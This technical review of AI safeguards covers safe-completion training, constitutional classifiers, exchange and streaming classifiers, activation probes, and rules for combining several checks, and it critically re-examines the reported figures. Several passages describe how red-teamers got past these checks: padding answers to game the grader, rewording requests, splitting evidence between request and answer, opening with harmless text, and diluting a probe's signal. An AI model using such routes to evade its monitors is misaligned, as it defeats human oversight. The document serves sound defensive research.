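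In the same evaluation, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scored 1 and a refusal with safety advice scored 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals.

Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An attack success rate that counts every harmful answer equally doesn't measure this kind of progress.

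Later outside tests are less encouraging. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) evaluated models that handle both images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, but it averaged only 7.9%, and larger models still tended either to refuse or to comply. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this more recent OpenAI model answered 99% of safe biology requests but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best systems on that test refuse over 90%, with safeguards around the model as well as inside it. Counting refusals may understate the safety of a model that gives harmless general answers, and SecureBio does not attribute the result to safe-completion training. Still, an operator would be unwise to rely on the main model's training alone.

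### Why the check still needs the request

Safe-completion training avoids guessing at a user's hidden motives, but it still takes stated intent into account. Both of the models that score answers during training receive the request along with the answer. If a user openly states a wish to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that it would otherwise allow.

There is also a more basic reason to check the answer together with the request: the answer's meaning can depend on it. "Yes, that amount would be enough" could be about flour or poison. Short answers are often ambiguous like this, and attackers can disguise longer ones so that they, too, seem harmless without the request.

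### Training a classifier from written rules

An outside harm check needs many examples of harmful and harmless answers, and real ones are scarce for subjects such as chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write the examples. They started with a "constitution", here a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and allow.

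1. Researchers write the list. For chemical weapons, the harmful side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless side includes explaining school chemistry.
2. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples without changing their meaning.
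4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns.
5. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.
6. They fine-tune one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new data. The list's harmless categories need as much care as its harmful ones. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. The team then greatly expanded the harmless categories, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. A later version refused about 1.7% and still covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

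The output classifier scores an answer at every token so that the system can stop it partway. Its training label, however, covers the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore train it to predict the final label from each incomplete version:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σₜ (error in predicting the final label at token t)

The first term keeps the classifier from losing its general language ability. During training, the researchers gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score so far. This matches deployment, where one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't restore it.

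To see what each part contributed, researchers replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the prototype. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal safety-trained model. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

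These figures depend on an automated measure of actionability. For each forbidden question, a model lists the details that an unrestricted model would typically supply, and a grader counts how many appear in the answer. The most successful testers exploited this method. Some asked for very long answers, which scored points through volume, and others reworded the question until it was nearly innocent. Sharma and colleagues concede that the grader had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information that would really help an attacker. Counting details is a reasonable way to approximate harm, but it can overstate the harm in a rambling answer.

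### Testing the exchange classifier

Anthropic replaced this pair of classifiers because testers had found ways to split the evidence between request and answer. Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. With the second disguise, the model kept about two thirds of its score, so an operator can't rely on the drop in quality to make such attacks harmless.

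The exchange classifier needed no separate training because the team had the classifier that judged requests continue through the answer. It scored new tokens in batches, using the whole conversation as context. Testers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

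| | Input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small enough for luck to explain the difference. Suppose that both systems were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. One would expect 3.7 of them. The probability of finding two or fewer is

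P(0) + P(1) + P(2) ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

The one-sided p-value is about 0.25, so a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four even if that classifier were no better. The calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if some testers submitted several variations on one discovery.

The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The replayed attacks support this view, since safety training lowered the success rate by about two points and the classifiers lowered it by far more. But a more capable model might also keep more detail in a disguised answer, which would have made the exchange classifier's task harder. The new exchange classifier was also larger than the old output classifier, so some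 of the improvement may come from its size and not from checking both sides of the exchange. The new system cost about 50% more to run.

Anthropic's two later systems also judge whole exchanges. One had 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and the other had 1 in 198,000. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 in 993,000 and, by the same calculation, a p-value of about 0.045. This result is suggestive, but the later tests used some new questions, different rewards and newer classifiers. The better argument for exchange classifiers is that they have access to evidence the old pair lacked.

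### When a classifier ignores the answer

A classifier that sees the request along with the answer may learn to judge only the request. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. A classifier that takes the answer into account should flag only the harmful one.

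Their first version flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer, as a classifier that judged the answers poorly would sometimes do, so it was probably relying on the request, which was the same for both answers. On the harmful answers, the first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The training data made this shortcut easy. Only 2.2% of the harmful answers contained any safe text before the harm, so the classifier could nearly always decide the label at the first token. Adding more harmless examples was not enough. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, the false positive rate halved but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the classifier came to treat whole topics as safe.

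It worked better to pair every safe answer with a harmful one that responded to the same request in similar words and at similar length. About half of the harmful answers began with safe text. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 such answers, then averaged its weights with those of the original. Average F1 on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the team designed the new training data partly around the first version's mistakes on the same test sets. The final classifier still missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

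Comparisons like Anthropic's would not reveal this shortcut. A classifier that blocked every suspicious request without reading the answer would stop attackers very well. It would also block benign but sensitive requests, which are too rare in ordinary traffic to raise the overall refusal rate much.

### Judging an answer while the model writes it

Chat assistants usually display an answer as the model writes it, so if a check runs only at the end, the user may already have read harmful text. A classifier can often detect harm earlier. Mishra and colleagues showed five classifiers only the beginning of each answer and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. After 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-answer scores. The best of them, a fine-tuned Llama Guard, scored 0.05 with the request alone,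 0.78 with 30% of the answer, and 0.885 with the full answer. The researchers didn't run a live monitor, and they acknowledge that an attacker could ask the model to begin with harmless text.

Flagging a harmful answer is useful only if the system acts on the flag at once. During Anthropic's first large test, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues traced the only report that had looked like a universal jailbreak to this error. Even without such an error, users may see harmful text that appears before the classifier flags it, unless the operator holds back a short stretch of text.

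Researchers disagree about what a streaming check should detect. One approach is to find the point where the text becomes harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that labels for whole answers can't show whether a classifier does this, because it could react to the request or to an early keyword and still get the final label right. The experiment in *NExT-Guard* (2026) suggests that some classifiers do react to such cues. People marked the first harmful token in 300 answers, and two existing streaming classifiers tended to flag the answers well before that token.

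Another approach treats an early alarm as desirable if harm would have followed. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) have a model continue each partial answer many times and train a classifier to predict how harmful the continuations will be. Their eight-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 81.9 on streamed answers, against 80.4 for a comparable classifier trained to find the boundary. Matched pairs would be a good test here too, since a real forecast should differ between two answers heading in different directions.

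### Probes, smoothing and the weighted loss

Running a second language model on every token takes a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues got a signal with much less computation by applying a linear probe to the main model's own activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

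The raw score at token t is

zₜ = v · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of activations from all layers, v is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. Positive scores point towards harm. Single tokens give erratic scores, so during training the researchers average the latest 16 and convert the average to a probability:

sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sₜ))

Suppose an article about fraud contains one alarming word that scores +12 and 15 other tokens that score −2 each. On its own, the word would give a probability of harm above 0.999. The average score is (12 − 30) / 16 = −1.1, which gives a probability of 0.25. If all 16 tokens scored +2, the probability would be 0.88. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

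Smoothing does not solve the problem of labels that cover the whole exchange. If an answer opens with harmless advice and ends with a scam email, its label is "harmful", and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position a weight that grows with its harm score:

wₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × errorₜ

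The error is −ln pₜ for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1. For example, if an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +2, the weights are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so nearly all the weight falls on the last position.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
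|---|---|---|
| Harmful (the last part is a scam email) | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless (the last part is a false alarm) | 0.74 | 2.10 |

With equal weights, training penalizes the probe heavily for correctly judging the opening harmless and only lightly for a false alarm. The softmax weights reverse this. Training should penalize false alarms heavily because, in a streaming system, a single one is enough to cut off an honest user's answer.

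The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts it had not seen in training. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most, to about 1.4% when the probe used every layer. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In Anthropic's current system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This adds only about 1% to the computation required, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

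In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers at Google found that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. Training them on long requests helped but cost more than ten times as much.

Smoothing also makes very short harmful answers harder to catch. If thirteen tokens score −3 and the next three score +8, the average is −0.9 and the answer passes. Lenin and colleagues required their English classifier to react to answers of only one to three tokens, so it raises an alarm after one token with a harm probability of at least 0.975 or two in a row with at least 0.70 each. They point out that standard test sets contain too few short harmful answers to reveal this weakness.

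### Requiring harm signals to agree

Even with smoothing, specialist vocabulary can set off a probe, because biologists discussing a pathogen use many of the same words as someone planning an attack. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, argue that the softmax weights make this worse by letting one high-scoring passage dominate.

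Their method keeps the 16-token averages but scores a whole exchange by the mean of its eight highest windows:

S = (sum of the 8 highest sₜ) / 8

A second term discourages uneven scores. Each window gets a weight uₜ between 0 and 1 that rises with its harm score, and the penalty is the weighted variance around the weighted mean μ:

penalty = Σₜ uₜ (sₜ − μ)² / Σₜ uₜ

total loss = error in S + 0.01 × penalty

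The penalty applies only to harmless training examples, where an isolated peak is likely to be a false alarm. A harmful exchange may correctly produce several separate peaks, such as one at the request and another at a later elaboration. When the researchers applied the penalty to every example, performance usually fell.

A single extreme token could meet the eight-window requirement by itself, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and the token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from smoother training and the variance penalty rather than from separate pieces of evidence.

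The method improves detection where false alarms must be rare. He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in recall at a fixed 1% false positive rate, in a comparison where the earlier probe already had an AUC of 97.4%. The next table breaks down the gain on chemical-weapons exchanges, using a version of AUC that gives more weight to low false positive rates.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
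|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight highest windows, with penalty on harmless examples | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Most of the gain comes from changing how the method combines windows. Llama's results varied by two to three points between runs, so its improvement is less certain than the others. The choice of activations mattered more. On the same kind of exchange, probes on the model's intermediate processing layers (the "MLP" activations) scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the activations researchers usually use.

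On general high-stakes conversations, the new method beat the softmax-weighted probe by about one point or less. With Llama, a fine-tuned language model did much better there, scoring 74.0 against 66.5. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, which leaves less room for evidence to build up. Phishing emails are also short, so an operator worried mainly about fraud might gain little from this method.

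He and colleagues tested only attacks prepared in advance. They expect that someone who knew about the probe could surround harmful text with enough harmless material to dilute the signal. The method still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms, because expert discussion can produce the same steady pattern of scores as sustained planning.

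## Combining the two verdicts into one decision

When the intent check and the harm check agree, the system can follow them. They often disagree, so the operator needs a rule for those cases. In the staff phishing exercise, for example, the request gives an acceptable purpose, but the draft is an email that a criminal could use.

### The available rules

| Rule | The system blocks when | Intent check approves the staff exercise, harm check objects |
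|---|---|---|
| Either objects | At least one check objects | Blocked |
| Both object | The two checks both object | Released |
| Majority vote | More than half of three or more checks object | Depends on the other checks |
| Weighted score | A weighted sum of the checks' scores passes a threshold | Depends on the scores and weights |
| Judge | Another model reads the checks' reasons and decides to block | Depends on the reasons |

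The first two rules trade one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the checks wrongly flag shares *a* and *b* of legitimate exchanges, and their mistakes are independent:

false positive rate if either can block = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

false positive rate if both must object = a × b

If the two checks err independently and each wrongly flags 10% of legitimate exchanges, blocking when either check objects stops 19% of legitimate exchanges, while blocking only when both object stops 1%. If each check misses 10% of harmful exchanges, the first rule misses 1% of them and the second misses 19%.

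The checks' mistakes are seldom independent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) states that when an objection from any one check is enough, the combined false alarm rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. The combined rate therefore tends to rise as an operator adds checks, unless each check requires stronger evidence before flagging anything. In the paper's test, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes in traffic, the best pair detected 48, and a third classifier did not increase that number.

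A weighted score keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict discards, such as how close each check came to flagging a problem. But a low score on one check can offset a high score on the other. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, the system would still release a draft that scores 0.9 for harm to a scammer whose cover story lowered the intent score to 0.05, because the average is 0.475.

Votes can also be weighted. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which weighting each model's vote by its confidence did slightly better than a simple majority vote, but only after the researchers had corrected the confidence estimates.

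The right rule also depends on which mistake is worse. For its safety benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons chose a rule that missed as few violations as possible and gave repeatable results, according to *AILuminate* (2025). MLCommons keeps the rule secret so that developers can't use it to get a perfect score.

### Two analysts and a judge

Thota and colleagues use a judge. Their verifier works in five steps:

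1. The assistant drafts an answer, and the system holds it back.
2. A Safety Analyst reads the request and the draft and reports any harm in the draft. Its instructions are to consider how usable and how serious the material is, and to look past alarming words.
3. A Task Analyst reads the same two texts, classifies the request and assesses whether its purpose is legitimate.
4. Each analyst reads the other's report and may revise its own.
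5. A Judge reads both rounds and allows or blocks the draft.

The same language model (Gemini-3-Flash in the main experiments) fills all three roles, with different instructions for each. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing the instructions, without any training.

The Task Analyst chooses among five types of request. Generative requests ask for new content, and regenerative requests ask the model to translate, summarise or otherwise rework existing text. Instructional requests ask for steps to follow. Contextual requests place sensitive material in an educational, research or creative setting, and multi-turn requests spread it over several messages. The regenerative type is meant to prevent false alarms, because translating a text adds little to what the user already has. But a translated text can still be harmful, as a bomb-making guide would be, so the Safety Analyst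 judges the content whatever the type.

Two rules guide the Judge when the analysts disagree. If the Safety Analyst finds severely harmful content that is practical and step-by-step, that finding outweighs the type of request. If the Task Analyst finds a clearly benign purpose and the Safety Analyst has flagged only ambiguous, surface-level content, the Judge should lean towards releasing the draft. Otherwise, the Judge decides which analysis better explains the exchange.

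### One training email, two drafts

Suppose the security officer asks for a fake password-reset email to test the staff, and the assistant could write either of two drafts. Draft A poses as the company's own help desk and has a blank where the link should go. Draft B imitates a well-known bank, addresses the bank's customers and is ready to send. The verifier might handle them as follows.

| Step | Draft A | Draft B |
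|---|---|---|
| Safety Analyst, first round | Deceptive, but unusable as written: some concern | A usable phishing email: serious concern |
| Task Analyst, first round | New content for a staff exercise: plausible purpose | New content for a staff exercise: plausible purpose |
| Safety Analyst, second round | The internal sender and missing link fit the stated exercise: less concern | The stated purpose doesn't make the email less usable: no change |
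| Task Analyst, second round | No change | A staff test needs no message to a bank's customers: purpose now doubtful |
| Judge | Release | Block |

The second round matters most for draft B because the Task Analyst revises its assessment of the user's purpose after the Safety Analyst flags how usable the email is.

A third draft, a help-desk notice with everything filled in, would be harder to decide on because it is exactly what the officer asked for. The Task Analyst would have no reason to withdraw its approval, nor the Safety Analyst its objection. If the Judge counts a finished phishing email as severe practical harm, its first rule requires it to block the draft. Thota and colleagues seem to accept this outcome, since their example of a disguised attack is a phishing email requested for employee-awareness training. The system would then refuse the honest officer, as it would under the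 either-objects rule.

### How the rules compared

Thota and colleagues tested the simple rules and their own system with the same underlying model. The last two columns below show what the measured rates would give for an invented batch of 1,000 sensitive requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Harmful caught, of 100 | Legitimate blocked, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
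| Task Analyst only | 0.779 | 0.108 | 0.811 | 78 | 97 |
| Safety Analyst only | 0.891 | 0.172 | 0.858 | 89 | 155 |
| One model reasoning step by step | 0.841 | 0.116 | 0.861 | 84 | 104 |
| Either objects | 0.941 | 0.221 | 0.868 | 94 | 199 |
| Both object | 0.704 | 0.042 | 0.806 | 70 | 38 |
| Majority vote | 0.867 | 0.101 | 0.882 | 87 | 91 |
| One round | 0.889 | 0.078 | 0.901 | 89 | 70 |
| Full system, two rounds | 0.918 | 0.062 | 0.927 | 92 | 56 |

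A rule that blocks an exchange if either analyst objects catches two more harmful exchanges than the full system but also blocks 143 more legitimate ones. That trade-off is poor for phishing, though an operator worried about a rare and catastrophic harm might accept it. A rule that requires both analysts to object blocks 18 fewer legitimate exchanges than the full system but misses 22 more harmful ones. Majority voting falls between these two rules, but Thota and colleagues never identify the voters, and two analysts can't form a majority when they disagree.

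The analysts disagreed, leaving the Judge a dispute to resolve, on 23.7% of harmful exchanges, which is the 94.1% that the either-objects rule caught minus the 70.4% that the both-object rule caught. The same subtraction gives 17.9% for legitimate exchanges. If the Judge always followed the analysts when they agreed, it blocked about 90% of the disputed harmful exchanges and 11% of the disputed legitimate ones. For the one-round version, the figures are 78% and 20%. These are estimates, because the analysts could change their verdicts in the second round and the Judge could overrule them both. Still, resolving nine in ten disputes correctly would be impressive, since the same model plays both analysts and the Judge.

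The two analysts made mistakes on the same exchanges more often than chance would predict. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 2.4% of harmful exchanges (0.221 × 0.109) and wrongly flagged 1.9% of legitimate ones. Instead, the either-objects rule missed 5.9% of harmful exchanges, and the both-object rule blocked 4.2% of legitimate ones. Some overlap is expected, since the same model plays both analysts and both read the same texts.

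Using models from different developers helps less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Going beyond five judges added almost nothing. Giving the checks different evidence may work better. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings using three classifiers that shared the same model but received different inputs. Their mistakes partly offset one another, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single classifier.

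The false positive rates appear to come from three sets of harmless requests that look risky. The full system wrongly blocked 6.6% of requests from OR-Bench, 5.4% from XSTest and 6.5% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. A single model reasoning step by step blocked 10% to 13%. These sets are demanding tests of whether a system overreacts to wording, but they probably contain few requests like the security officer's, where a correct answer could also be used in an attack. The false positive rate on those requests could be much higher.

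### Results across 18 datasets

Thota and colleagues also compared the full system with earlier defences on 18 datasets. The table gives the average F1 in each category and repeats the better of their verifier's two one-sided scores for comparison.

| Category | Strongest baseline | Best one-sided version | Full system | Full system's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.928 | 0.912 (request only) | 0.961 | 3.9% |
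| Prompt injection | 0.846 | 0.846 (request only) | 0.934 | 5.8% |
| Phishing | 0.958 | 0.956 (request only) | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| Malicious code | 0.856 | 0.889 (answer only) | 0.927 | 5.1% |
| Harmful content | 0.902 | 0.926 (answer only) | 0.958 | 3.6% |
| Average of the five categories | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.952 | 4.1% |

For jailbreaks, prompt injection and phishing, the versions that read only one text did no better than the earlier defences, which also read only one text in those categories. Most of the improvement there therefore seems to come from reading both texts.

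The headline averages, 0.952 against 0.898, weight each category equally, although phishing has one dataset and jailbreaks have five. Weighting each dataset equally gives 0.950 against 0.892, so the choice of weighting makes little difference.

The choice of underlying model matters more. The full system ran on Gemini-3-Flash, while several of the earlier defences are small fine-tuned classifiers. When Thota and colleagues ran their system on Llama-3-8B, an older and much smaller open model, its average fell to 0.921, which is still above the baselines but by less than half the original margin. It scored about the same as the earlier defences on jailbreaks (0.930 against 0.928), slightly worse on phishing (0.951 against 0.958), and clearly better on prompt injection (0.902 against 0.846).

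For malicious code, the only baseline was Thota and colleagues' own single model reasoning step by step. That model is also the fairest comparison overall, because it and the full system both use Gemini-3-Flash. Its average across the five categories, calculated from the dataset results, was 0.882, so the full system leads by seven points. Thota and colleagues report a lead of eight points because they give the single model's average as 0.872, which doesn't match their own table.

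### Figures that do not fit together

The error in the single model's average is small, but other discrepancies are larger. Thota and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of unsafe examples that get past the defence. This equals one minus recall, so a recall of 0.918 should give a rate of 8.2%, but they report 4.1%.

The 4.1% rate is exactly half of 8.2%, but dividing the missed attacks by all the examples, half of which were safe, doesn't explain the difference. That would halve the rate for every version, and not all of the rates are halved.

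| Version | Missed, according to recall | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct answer | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| One model reasoning step by step | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| One round | 11.1% | 7.1% |
| Full system | 8.2% | 4.1% |

The mismatch also affects how the full system compares with the single model that reasons step by step. The full system lets through about half as many harmful exchanges as the single model when measured by recall, but about a third as many when measured by the reported attack success rates.

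The most likely explanation is that the two measures come from different samples. The 4.1% matches the average over the five categories, while the recall comes from a separate test of the system's components. Neither the main text nor the appendix identifies the examples used in that test. Even so, the table of running costs lists the 4.1% beside the F1 from the component test, as if both came from the same sample.

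On all five jailbreak datasets and the phishing dataset, the attack success rate equals one minus F1 to three decimal places. If the attack success rate is one minus recall, precision and recall must be practically identical on all six datasets, which is possible but would be a remarkable coincidence.

Another check uses simple counting. For any two yes-or-no verdicts on the same examples,

recall (either objects) + recall (both object) = recall (first check) + recall (second check)

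The rates for the two rules should add up to the same total as the rates for the two analysts, because an exchange that both checks flag counts twice in each total and an exchange that only one flags counts once. But the rules sum to 0.941 + 0.704 = 1.645, and the analysts sum to 0.779 + 0.891 = 1.670. The false positive totals also differ (0.263 against 0.280), and rounding can account for only about 0.002. Thota and colleagues may have run the analysts again for each version, and language models often give different answers to the same question. They may also have applied the rules to verdicts that the analysts had already revised. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but a gap of 2.5 points is too small to change which rule is stricter.

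The full system's average F1 also differs between the text accompanying one set of results, which gives 0.953, and the component test, which gives 0.927. The dataset figures give 0.952, close to the first value. Harder safe examples could explain part of the drop to 0.927, since the component test's false positive rates are identical to the averages on OR-Bench, XSTest and the harmless part of WildJailbreak for the four versions in both tables. But harder safe examples can't lower recall. A 4.1% attack success rate implies 95.9% recall, and with a false positive rate of 6.2%, F1 on a balanced sample would still be about 0.95. The harmful examples must therefore have differed as well, or one of the figures is wrong.

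Thota and colleagues report sampling 8,000 examples from each dataset, half of them safe. But they also report that AdvBench has 520 examples and StrongReject has 313, all of them harmful. The safe examples must have come from somewhere else, and precision and F1 both depend on how hard those examples were to classify.

The appendix also casts doubt on the design itself. According to the main text, the analysts reach their first verdicts independently, so that an alarming draft can't bias the assessment of the user's purpose. But the Task Analyst's published instructions include evaluating the Safety Analyst's analysis, and its first message in the sample conversation starts from that analysis. The instructions also mention only generative and regenerative requests, and the Judge's omit the rule about severe harm. Thota and colleagues present the instructions as representative of one setting,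 so the tested versions may have been fuller.

In the sample conversation, a user asks how a film character might cover up a crime. All three roles label the exchange unsafe from the start, so the Judge has no conflict to resolve. The claim that a third round adds little accuracy is also unsupported, because the section cited for it has no three-round results.

The ranking of the versions is more reliable than any single figure. In both sets of results, the full system beats one round, one round beats a single model reasoning step by step, and step-by-step reasoning beats a single direct answer. This order holds on all 18 datasets.

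### AutoDefense

Thota and colleagues were not the first to divide the work among several roles. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, deliberately kept the user's request away from their verifier, because a jailbreak that fools the assistant might also fool the defence. One agent describes the intention behind the draft answer. A second infers what plain request could have produced it, and a third gives the verdict. (Thota and colleagues' comparison of earlier work wrongly lists AutoDefense as reading the request and not the answer.)

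Zeng and colleagues collected five answers from GPT-3.5 to each of 390 harmful questions, using one kind of attack. Without a defence, 55.74% of the attacks succeeded. A defence of three agents running on Llama-2-13B reduced that to 7.95%. A single agent told to go through the same steps reduced it to 9.44%, so most of the protection came from the steps rather than from dividing them among agents.

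Results with other models complicate the picture further. The table gives percentages for one agent and for three.

| Model playing the agents | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False positives, one agent | False positives, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 9.44 | 7.95 | 9.24 | 6.76 |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.69 | 6.05 | 3.00 | 13.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.87 | 3.13 | 17.16 | 37.32 |
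| GPT-3.5 | 7.44 | 13.95 | 4.44 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33 | 22.31 | 37.84 | 2.40 |

Of the nine models tested, only Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-33B improved on both measures. For most of the others, adding agents worked like moving a threshold, making the system stricter or more lenient depending on the model.

Adding a different kind of model worked better. Zeng and colleagues gave the Llama-2-7B version a fourth agent, the safety classifier Llama Guard, which judged the draft together with the inferred requests. The false positive rate fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, while the attack success rate rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. This attack success rate was nearly the same as the single agent's, but the false positive rate was well under half.

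Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with three attacks, using GPT-3.5 for the agents. They used GPT-4.1 to judge which answers were actually harmful.

| Attack | Harmful answers released by one, two and three agents | Harmless answers blocked by one, two and three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 5, 36 and 41 of 190 | 27, 7 and 2 of 200 |
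| Second attack | 5, 29 and 31 of 116 | 200, 26 and 3 of 274 |
| Third attack | 6, 82 and 139 of 215 | 110, 40 and 19 of 175 |

Wit and Pang's abstract credits multi-agent systems with greater resistance to jailbreaks, "especially by reducing false negatives". They count harmless answers as the positive class, so their false negatives are harmless answers that the system blocked, not harmful answers that it released. The system released more harmful answers with every added agent, and against the third attack the three-agent version released nearly two thirds of them. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may leave no agent with the full context. Some labels are debatable, such as a harmful label for an answer that merely named programming languages used in malware, but this can't explain the rise in released harmful answers from 6 to 139.

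Thota and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every role both texts. They publish one-round scores only for Gemini-3-Flash, so it is unclear whether the second round helps with other models.

### Debate, votes and written policy

Other systems set the agents against each other. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a courtroom pattern for content moderation, in which one agent prosecutes, another defends and a third decides. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, built such a system and gave the agents relevant passages from written safety policies. After the debate, the judge scores the answer from 1 to 3 for breaking the policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger:

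total = policy score + practical score

A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. As is common with added scores, a low score can offset a high one. An answer with the highest practical danger score but the lowest policy score gets a 4, so practical danger alone can never get an answer rated unsafe.

CourtGuard, using an open model with 20 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.904 after one round of debate and 0.900 after two on human-labelled answers produced by nine kinds of attack. A single model of the same size, trained to follow a written policy, also scored 0.900. Several agents voting without the policy scored 0.749. The written policy therefore seems to matter much more than the debate, but the human labels followed the same policy, which favours systems that read it. When the agents ran on Llama-3-70B, a second round raised F1 from 0.861 to 0.895.

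*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that debate helps by itself. It models each agent's belief as a tally of support for each possible answer. When an agent reads the others' answers, it adds them to its tally. Suppose 6 of an agent's 10 points support the right answer, and it reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average, three of those answers will be right, so the new tally will be 9 of 15, which is still 60%. Debate can move an individual agent's belief either way, but the expected belief stays the same.

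Voting helps in this model. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. In experiments on seven tasks, mostly question answering, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy. Five copies averaged 76.9% with a simple vote and at most 73.8% with debate.

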